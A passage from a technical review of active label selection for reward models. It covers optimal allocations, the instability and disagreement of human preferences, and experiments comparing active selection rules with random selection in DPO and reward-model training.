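The guarantee covers the whole procedure, but the claim of near-optimality applies only to the term containing ρ*. The other terms can be far larger. With the paper's constants, the warm-up alone would take more than 235 million labels in the 100-comparison example, compared with a lower bound of 3,590. The result shows how the number of labels needed depends on the difficulty of the pool, but it doesn't give a realistic label budget. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun use a practical version whose warm-up takes five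 labels per feature.

Their second algorithm is a greedy rule that avoids the optimisation. For each comparison, it takes the half-width of the confidence interval and subtracts the absolute value of the estimated gap. The result is the distance by which the interval must shrink before it no longer includes zero, and the algorithm labels the comparison for which this is largest. The following invented example has three candidates:

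| Comparison | Estimated gap | Interval | Half-width minus absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Q | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 0.6 |

The widest-interval rule would label P, whose winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the estimated gap closest to zero, would label Q. The greedy rule chooses R, because its winner is in doubt and its interval has the furthest to shrink. Zhao and Jun prove an advantage for this rule only in the canonical instance, and the evidence for it elsewhere is experimental.

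### What the experiments found

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They used a fixed language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to turn the text into features, and trained only a linear scoring layer. Each method chose comparisons in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 random splits into training and test data. The baselines were random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design, the widest-interval rule and selective sampling. Selective sampling goes through the pool in random order and takes the first comparison whose lower confidence limit is below a threshold.

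The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This fits the greedy score, whose half-width is close to the quantity D-optimal design uses and whose estimated gap is the quantity uncertainty sampling uses.

Zhao and Jun also checked whether the trained models could pick good responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the reward model chose one of eight responses, and two larger reward models scored the choice. They divided the greedy rule's improvement over each baseline by that baseline's improvement over a random choice. For example, if a random choice scored 0, the baseline 1.0 and the greedy rule 1.1, the improvement would be 10%. The greedy rule beat every baseline at all three budgets under both larger models. Its lead was largest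 over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

These experiments can't test the theory's main prediction, that a large share of the budget should go to repeated labels for near-ties. The dataset has one recorded label for each comparison, so asking again would return the same answer. The results show that the greedy rule chooses useful comparisons when each can have only one label.

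A simulation with known preferences comes closer. Its pool had 100 comparisons with 15 features. Sixty of the comparisons were easy, with gaps of 0.61 to 1.00. The other 40 had gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09, so only 51% to 52% of people would prefer the better response. On its own, a comparison that close would need between about 2,100 and 8,400 labels, but these 40 shared most of their feature structure, so labels for one also gave information about the others.

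At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the practical version of the first algorithm had settled more comparisons than any of the five baselines. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the others because it concentrated on the 40 hard comparisons and left many of the easy ones with wide intervals. A good allocation therefore has to do more than target near-ties. However, a comparison counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is close to the quantity the algorithm is designed to improve. The budgets were also large, since 20,000 labels is enough to label the whole pool 200 times.

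### Noisy answers in matching markets

Research on stable matching made a similar change once it stopped assuming that an interview reveals a person's true ranking. In *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty*, a platform repeatedly tries matchings, and each participant on one side reports a noisy score for their assigned partner. The other side's preferences are known. The goal is to find the stable matching that is best for the uncertain side, with probability at least 1 − δ.

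The simplest strategy tries every pair equally often until it has probably ranked even the two closest candidates correctly. As with comparisons, the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap. For 20 residents and 20 hospitals, with scores between 0 and 1, a smallest gap of 0.05 and δ at 10%, the paper's formula gives 7,190 trials of each pair, or 143,800 matchings. If interviews were exact, one per pair would be enough.

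Many of these trials are unnecessary. When residents apply in order of preference, deferred acceptance never uses the part of a resident's ranking below their final partner, so the platform needs to know each ranking only down to that point. In simulations, a stopping rule based on this fact made little difference when the gaps were random but saved many trials when the larger gaps were near the top of the rankings. A strategy that also concentrated trials on the unresolved parts of those rankings did best in both cases.

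The platform also has to try matchings that the evidence suggests are unstable. In one example with three participants on each side, a resident's early scores wrongly place one hospital above another. If the platform uses only matchings that might be stable, it never sends the resident back to the overrated hospital, so it never corrects the error.

The paper left a lower bound for future work. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026) gives one for markets where neither side's preferences are known. It has the same form as Zhao and Jun's bound, with ln(1/(2.4δ)) times a quantity that depends on the alternative market hardest to rule out. Computing this quantity is computationally hard, as finding the smallest set of interviews was. No algorithm is yet known to match the bound.

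For the simpler problem of finding the best of several options, however, Athanasopoulos and colleagues note that a method called Track-and-Stop approaches the corresponding lower bound as δ shrinks. This is because finding out roughly which options are close takes a limited number of samples, while the number needed for proof keeps growing as δ shrinks. With exact answers, by contrast, any method of finding the ranking of 100 responses needs, in the worst case, more than five times as many comparisons as proving it. Noise can therefore make an oracle a more attainable standard, at least when the required confidence is very high.

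Athanasopoulos and colleagues also carry over the idea that a few preferences can be enough to establish a matching. Their algorithm records that a participant prefers one candidate to another once the candidates' confidence intervals no longer overlap. It stops when the recorded preferences determine the best stable matching, whatever the remaining preferences are. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (2024), which looks for any stable matching, likewise finds uniform sampling wasteful and uses the known preferences of one side to guide exploration.

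Suppose a market has two residents and two hospitals, where both residents prefer hospital h1 and both hospitals prefer resident r1. Then r1 and h1 must be matched, which leaves r2 and h2 with each other regardless of their preferences. If the gap between the two candidates is 0.5 for r1 and h1 but 0.05 for r2 and h2, learning every preference by uniform sampling takes 32,482 matchings at δ = 5%, according to the formulas in the paper, while learning only the preferences of r1 and h1, which determine the matching, takes 326.

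In a matching market, near-ties therefore require many comparisons only if they affect the outcome. The same is true in reward modelling when the target is the best response, since the order of the sixth and seventh responses is then irrelevant. Zhao and Jun's target includes the winner of every pair, so every near-tie adds to the number of comparisons needed.

### What the oracle allocation assumes

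The oracle allocation treats every winner as equally important. In the pool of 100 comparisons, the near-tie accounts for 47% of the minimum number of labels, although choosing the wrong response there would matter less than in any other comparison. Excluding it would reduce the minimum from 3,590 labels to 1,892. Zhao and Jun assume that no gap is exactly zero, since a single tie would make this minimum infinite. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss relaxing the search for the best option to accept any option within a set tolerance of the best. A similar tolerance would be sensible for reward models, especially as, in some experiments, pairs with large quality gaps made better training data.

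The allocation also requires the model to be correct, with the right features and a logistic relation between gaps and labels. If it is, labels for one comparison can determine the answer to another that nobody has labelled. If the second comparison depends on something the features leave out, the same labels may lead to a confident but wrong answer, and the confidence interval will not reflect the error. Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed in their experiments partly so that their analysis would apply. When developers train the whole network, the features change as labels arrive, so the oracle allocation would change too.

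Answers must also be independent. A 60% majority could mean that everyone chooses A six times out of ten, or that 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. In the second case, asking 21 people the same question five times each would give 105 labels but only 21 independent answers. The minimum of 106 labels would then require 106 different people, and many annotation teams are smaller than that (InstructGPT's had about 40).

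Finally, θ* has to stay the same while the labels come in, and one set of weights has to describe all the annotators. Repeating a question brings the estimate closer to θ* only if θ* doesn't change, and people's answers to the same comparison can change for reasons other than chance.

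## When preferences are not fixed

Collecting more labels cancels out random errors around a fixed reward, but not errors that most of the answers share. If people tend to choose whichever response appears on the right, a thousand labels will give a precise estimate that still includes that bias.

Averaging also can't find a preference where people have none, or where they form one only while answering. It can't turn last month's preferences into today's, or a lasting disagreement between two people into a single opinion. Computing the offline optimum requires knowing the true preferences, and in these cases it isn't clear what they are.

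### How often people change their answers

Most preference datasets record only one answer per person to each comparison, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected some answers twice. Its 87 participants chose between two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

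With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some of the changed answers may have been ties rather than reversals. The researchers still thought the slight preferences were too unreliable, so they tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study of pairwise choices, in which participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 6–20% of answers to a repeated comparison differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the comparison. Answers changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

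The two studies' results are closer than they seem. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will answer the same way twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If they depart from it 6% of the time, the probability is 89%. Independent noise around a fixed preference can therefore produce a repeat rate of 68%, so that rate isn't evidence of changing preferences.

Timing can help separate the two explanations, because independent noise should cause as many changes after an hour as after two weeks. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. The correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, so there was some drift, but time explained little of the variation.

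People's answers are also unstable on subjects other than AI responses and moral dilemmas. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that 200 people questioned twice, two weeks apart, gave the same answer to 80% of social-survey items and 58% of personality items, and made the same choice in 53% of economic games. Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for pairs.

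### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers call an answer a "non-attitude" when the person has no opinion on the question but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets contain many such answers. They looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, where 100 people score how harmful prompts are. They compared each person's scores for pairs of similar items and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

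| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Typical annotator's inconsistent share | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and a person may reasonably give different scores to different responses. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found inconsistency in 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

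Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed while answering, 4 as measurement errors such as misreading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude case, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

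These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for having inconsistent scores. Their classification also relied on judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but this is also uncertain. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also counts 44 places where a participant rated a duplicate, which it attributes to one prompt receiving identical responses. If these are the same cases, people may have scored the copies side by side, and the scores would then show careless use of the scale rather than change over time.

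A person can rate responses inconsistently and still compare them consistently. Someone who scores everything 30 points lower in the afternoon will still prefer the same response.

If people have no preference between two options, the offline optimum has no true answer to prove, but repeated labels can still appear to prove one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

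Suppose two identical responses always appear in the same order, and 80% of people choose the one on the right. The formula for noisy labels gives a minimum of about 11 labels for the benchmark to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the right-hand response is better, even though the two are identical. If the order is random, the split becomes even, and no finite number of labels can establish a winner, so the benchmark never finishes.

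Letting people answer "about the same" would help, because the target could then leave out pairs on which people are indifferent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks were ties. But some people will probably still express a preference they don't have.

### Preferences formed while answering

People may care about several qualities of a response without having decided how much each one matters. They then form a preference from whatever comes to mind. One PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the score depended on whether the participant thought of the answer as balanced or evasive at the time.

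The wording of a question can affect which considerations come to mind. PluriHarms has two prompts that both ask how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels while defeating its safety systems. One person rated the first at 100 for harm and the second at 0. The average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. Independent noise would not produce a 15-point gap between averages, so if the two requests are equivalent, as one researcher judged them to be, the wording probably had an effect.

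Changing the question can even reverse the apparent winner. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users preferred a language model's original responses to those of a retrained version when asked about their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version significantly more often. It may then have been more popular than the original, but its lead over an even split wasn't statistically significant.

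The preferences people report also depend on the answer format. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models, then asked them to rank the conversations and score them from 0 to 100. The two methods gave the same favourite in only 68.8% of trials, although people used both in the same session. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had earlier found that human ratings and rankings of the same responses often disagreed.

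Wu tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their decisions. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants didn't report the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised the response they had just rejected. They saw only one response at that stage and may have forgotten the other, so this doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if asked again. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which such swaps influenced people's later choices, so even asking for a reason might affect the answers that follow.

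When earlier questions influence later answers, a certificate has to specify the order of the questions as well as which questions to ask. Suppose response A is more accurate and response B is briefer. An annotator who has just compared two responses that differ only in accuracy may still be thinking about accuracy and choose A. The same annotator may choose B after comparing two responses that differ only in length.

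Nine comparisons between neighbours prove a ranking of ten responses, and they can be asked in 362,880 orders. If the order affects the answers, different orders may prove different rankings. Someone who knew how the annotator would react to every sequence could choose questions that create a desired preference. The offline optimum would then be the smallest number of questions needed to lead the annotator to a result.

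### Preferences that change

Some changes in preference are improvements. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated chatbot responses, acted on them, and then often revised their ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. The later ratings are probably the better guide because people had by then found out whether the advice worked.

Using AI can also change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a 28-day study in which 981 people had short daily conversations with a chatbot. Their preference for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In separate experiments, a five-minute conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one afterwards, even if they had asked for a human. These studies concern whom people want to talk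 to, not which of two responses they prefer, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

General preferences can be much more stable than individual choices. A person can want "clear and honest answers" for years and still change their mind about which of two answers is clearer. In 2023, the PRISM-X participants described how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, 92.0% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, although almost half made edits, mostly small ones. Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

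A certificate goes out of date when the preferences it proves change. If each of the 99 answers that prove a ranking of 100 responses independently has a 1% chance of reversing in a week, the chance that all 99 still hold after a week is about 37%. Near-ties, which need the most labels, are especially likely to reverse because a small shift in reward is enough. The winner could change before the team finishes labelling.

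Active selection has a further problem when preferences change, because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed once during a series of up to 50 comparisons. The simulations followed up *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study of repeated kidney decisions. All the methods kept answers from before the change in their training data. When preferences depended on ten features and changed after 20 or 30 comparisons, the two active methods predicted choices no better than random selection for the rest of the series, and sometimes worse. With five features, the better active method usually regained its lead within about 20 comparisons.

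The same simulations show that the type of noise matters even if preferences don't drift. The better active method kept its lead when the noise affected only the final answer, but mostly lost it when the weights varied from question to question. One reason may be that varying weights cause more noise when the responses' features differ more, so comparing very different responses no longer makes the answer more reliable.

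Using only recent answers in a benchmark assumes that the latest preference is the right one. In the kidney study, the most consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers the better target, or they may have been tired, which would favor the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't separate these explanations.

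### Lasting disagreement

Two people may each have fixed preferences and still need different certificates. Suppose one ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, D, A, C. The first ranking needs the comparisons A–B, B–C and C–D, while the second needs B–D, D–A and A–C. These two sets don't overlap, so a single list that proves both rankings must contain all six pairs, as many as the all-pairs baseline.

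Combining consistent answers from different people can produce inconsistent majority preferences. Suppose three people rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no majority ranking to prove. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

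Agreement rates alone can't show how much of the disagreement between experts is lasting and how much is noise. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law than on the arts, but each expert normally saw a pair only once. An expert who saw the same pair again would almost always repeat their answer if the disagreement is lasting, but would agree with themselves only about as often as with a colleague if it is independent noise around a shared preference.

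A model that predicts the majority's choice can exceed 71.4% accuracy, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound. If opinion splits 83–17 on every pair, two people agree about 71% of the time, but the model is right 83% of the time. The limit is close to 71% only if people all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

### A distribution of choices as the target

A defender of the benchmark can reply that its target is the distribution of choices in a stated population and setting, not a single true preference. The population and setting might be adults in Britain who see the two responses in random order with the same instructions. In a random-utility model, a person's reward for a response varies from one occasion to the next, but the probability of each choice is fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable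 weak preference, which may be suitable for training.

This does give the offline optimum a definite target. It also removes the problem with near-ties, because an even split is now an acceptable answer. Estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence takes at most about 385 independent labels, or $500 at $1.30 per label. Finding the winner of a 51–49 split takes at least 10,600 labels. But the new target takes more labels when the preference is clear. If 75% prefer A, the lower bound for identifying the winner is only about 16 labels.

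The reply works well for preferences formed while answering, if the contexts in the study resemble those in which people will use the system. The team can randomize the wording and order and average over them. The reply works less well for non-attitudes, because an even split could mean that nobody cares, or that half the people strongly prefer A and the other half B. A single chatbot would do equally well with either response in the first case, but would disappoint half its users in the second. Asking the same people again can help tell the two cases apart.

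A model with separate parameters for each annotator can represent this difference. Each person then has their own target and their own offline optimum. With exact answers, proving one person's ranking of 100 responses takes 99 comparisons, so proving 40 people's rankings separately takes 3,960. Fewer comparisons are needed if people are similar enough for one person's answers to help predict another's.

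The benefit of separate parameters may be small in practice. In PRISM-X, a model fine-tuned with individual preferences was the favourite after the first response in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for one trained on everyone's answers together, a borderline significant difference. After longer conversations, the rankings did not differ significantly, and the personalised model's average score was only 1.5 points higher out of 100. The preference data were two years old and included about 46 ratings per person, so a larger or newer dataset might have produced a larger benefit.

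Modelling each annotator still leaves open how to combine their preferences in a system that everyone uses, and this choice can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. The less variable half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the more variable half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

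The 18.6% figure may combine two comparisons. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five, and an appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the less variable half of annotators voted, and on 11 when only the more variable half did. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the figure does combine both comparisons, removing the more variable annotators changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

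The measure also compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated answers to the same prompt. An annotator who pays attention to severity, rating mild requests about a theme as harmless and severe ones as very harmful, may therefore count as inconsistent. Removing such annotators for quality control would here also remove most of the more permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

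Stating the population and setting makes the choice visible but doesn't justify it. For example, if using AI changes people's preferences, the team must decide whether to ask people before or after they have used the system for a month. If the team asks afterwards, a system could score well partly because it has changed what people want.

The same problem arises with two groups whose preferences never change. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another prefer response A to B. A panel with equal numbers from each group prefers A by 55 to 45, but one with 30% from the first group and 70% from the second prefers B by the same margin. Proving either result with 95% confidence takes at least 423 labels on average, and the labels can't show which panel the team should have asked.

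## What experiments against random selection show

Most recent experiments use a model as the annotator, so unstable human preferences hardly affect them. They rarely compute an optimum and instead compare active selection with random selection at the same label budget. This is a more demanding test than measuring the labels saved relative to labelling all pairs, because random selection benefits just as much from a reward model's ability to generalise. The results range from no gain to active selection beating random selection with a sixth of the labels or fewer.

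### Fine-tuning a language model directly

Several of these studies do without a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats the language model as its own reward model and gives each response an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the original model)

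Here β is a constant. Training uses the same logistic loss as an ordinary reward model to raise the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the other.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked pairs of them, and a judge labelled the pairs. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. The active selection rule first picks the prompts where the model is least sure what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It therefore avoids near-ties, although Oh and colleagues call it uncertainty-based.

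The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three seeds for each, and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and the active rule in 10, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. With GPT-5 or its smaller versions as the judge, however, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. For one model trained to be harmless, the win rate was 85.1% with random selection and 66.4% with the active rule.

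The active rule also took 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds for each cycle of selection and training instead of 9. The extra time matters less for a team buying human labels, because on a processor rented for $4 an hour it would cost about 19 cents per cycle, much less than one label at $1.30. It is a stronger objection when an inexpensive model supplies the labels or when the active rule brings no gain.

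Oh and colleagues found one possible benefit of the active rule, in runs prone to collapse. Training against a judge can ruin a model. In one case, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%. On the harmlessness task with the same judge, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points of accuracy on standard tests with random selection and none with the active rule.

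The evidence for this benefit is thin. The averages and standard deviations suggest that one of the three runs collapsed in each affected combination. That makes six collapsed runs out of 81 with random selection and three out of 81 with the active rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one combination, only the active rule had a collapse.

Melikidze and colleagues also used DPO but found large gains. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. A selection rule then chose one pair of responses per prompt. A large language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average won the comparison. The active rules used an ensemble of 20 small networks to predict each response's reward, and the spread of the predictions indicated the uncertainty.

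They compared nine rules:

- Random picks two of the 30 responses.
- UltraFeedback has four random responses judged and pairs the best with one of the others.
- MaxMin has all 30 judged and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs the responses of a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and assumes that the larger model's is better.
- InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain.
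- DTS and MaxMinLCB search for the best response, so they usually compare two good ones.
- DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two new rules, look for a large gap. DRTS draws plausible rewards at random and pairs a response that looks best in one draw with one that looks worst in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest win probability under the most favourable estimates.

The table gives each rule's improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The fine-tuning score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward-model score comes from RewardBench 2.

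| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average gap in judge's score | Fine-tuning | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
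| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for fine-tuning or 2 points for reward models. In fine-tuning, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection by 8.1 and 7.4 points. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs these two methods selected did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The three older active rules, InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB, did significantly worse than random selection.

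The active rules and random selection had the same number of labels, but the active rules needed more computation. They choose from all 30 responses per prompt, which took about 600 processor-hours to generate, whereas random selection needs only two. At $4 an hour, those hours would cost $2,400, compared with $78,000 for 60,000 human labels at $1.30 each.

Two other results make the gains less impressive. The best fine-tuning score came from DeltaQwen, which requires no labels. The advantage over random selection also shrank with other training methods. With one of them, SimPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points, DRTS pairs 18.1 and DeltaUCB pairs 17.5. Those leads of 1.5 and 0.9 points are small given that a separate test of SimPO found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. Random pairs with SimPO also beat every rule's result with DPO, although they needed a large dataset.

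*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller budgets. In each round, the language model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the method selects 50 of them for labeling. For each pair, it calculates how the implicit rewards of the two responses would change if the model's weights changed slightly. It prefers pairs for which these changes differ most and discounts directions that earlier pairs already cover, so the 50 pairs are both uncertain and varied.

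Lin and colleagues tested their method with three language models on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering long questions. It generally produced responses with higher rewards than random selection and two older active methods did. They plot the results as curves without stating a margin. On the Reddit posts, the methods ended with similar rewards for the largest model, and Lin and colleagues expect selection to matter less for larger models and noisier data. One of the older methods, on which Oh and colleagues based the rule they tested, did well on one model and worse than random selection on another.

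### Training a reward model

Random selection is harder to beat when the labels train a reward model. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, training on about 40,000 actively selected pairs, about a third fewer than the full dataset, worked as well as training on all of it. They suggest that variety matters more than large gaps in quality for this purpose.

Even the new rules' lead in the table is uncertain. DeltaUCB beat random selection by 6.1 points and DRTS by 3.4, both above the 2-point threshold. But when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five seeds, DeltaUCB averaged +28.2 and DRTS +27.7, about the same as random selection's +27.8 from a single run. The fine-tuning averages also fell, to +10.1 and +11.4, but were still more than twice the random score.

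Tuning explains some of the drop. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark score, while random selection had no settings to tune. If all 12 settings were equally good, the best score would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high by chance. Given the variation between seeds, that is 4.1 points for DRTS, enough to explain its fall of 3.5, but only 1.8 points for DeltaUCB, which fell by 5.7. The repeated runs may also have used the settings chosen for fine-tuning. A small advantage is still plausible, because DeltaUCB beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.1 points on all four collections of prompts tested.

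*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the published version of *Reviving The Classics*, reports a more consistent advantage. In each round, the researchers took 500 prompts with ten responses each, drew 20,000 possible pairs at random, and had each selection rule choose 125 to 1,000 of them. The reward model was a small network whose input was fixed numerical summaries of the text, and an existing reward model supplied the labels. The researchers then tested how well the new model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

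The best rules were two versions of D-optimal design, applied to the network's last layer. They beat random selection, a rule that picks the pairs predicted to be closest to a tie, and a rule that picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Their results also varied less across the five seeds. Shen and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't say how many labels the rules saved. Comparing responses to different prompts helped all the methods in most cases, and the near-tie rule most of all.

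The evidence from human labels is older. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, replayed recorded human comparisons of summaries. Their method adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts to a standard measure of the model's uncertainty. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training pool. An earlier study that used the uncertainty measure alone found no benefit over random selection. Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy, since the most uncertain pairs in a batch are often similar.

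### Judging all thirty responses

MaxMin collects as much information as the all-pairs baseline. Scores for 30 responses determine the winner of all 435 possible pairs, and MaxMin then uses only one of those pairs for training. Melikidze and colleagues ran it on four collections of prompts, with these improvements over the starting model:

| Prompts | Fine-tuning, MaxMin | Fine-tuning, DeltaUCB | Reward model, MaxMin | Reward model, DeltaUCB |
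|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +11.1 | +12.0 | +31.8 | +33.9 |
| Skywork | +10.8 | +9.5 | +32.5 | +26.2 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | +12.5 | +10.5 | +32.5 | +29.2 |
| Tulu 3 | +13.8 | +11.4 | +34.4 | +38.3 |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, which were used for the main results, DeltaUCB beat MaxMin on both measures, though its leads were only just above the significance thresholds. DeltaUCB judged two responses per prompt, while MaxMin judged every response. On the other prompts, MaxMin was better for fine-tuning by 1.3 to 2.4 points, and the reward-model results were mixed. Judging 15 times as many responses therefore improved fine-tuning modestly at most and did not consistently improve reward models.

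DeltaUCB could claim a saving of 93% against MaxMin but, as with all pairs, this percentage depends mainly on the size of the pool.

MaxMin uses every score, but it isn't an oracle either, because it assumes that the widest gap makes the best training pair, which may be wrong. DeltaQwen used no scores and still had higher fine-tuning scores than MaxMin on three of the four collections.

### Why the results differ

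Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both tested rules that look for large gaps. Oh and colleagues' rule lost to random selection, while Melikidze and colleagues' rules beat it easily. The difference between their pools of responses is probably an important reason. Oh and colleagues took all their responses from the model in training, so the responses were probably similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues took theirs from 30 models, including very weak and very strong ones.

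Melikidze and colleagues also tested DRTS with smaller pools:

| Models in the pool | Improvement in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +11.2 |
| 15 largest | +1.7 |
| 15 smallest | +7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +9.0 |

When the pool contained only the largest models, DRTS gained less than random selection did with the full pool. DRTS evidently needed poor responses to compare with the good ones. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test random selection in the pool of large models, so the experiment doesn't show whether DRTS would still beat it there.

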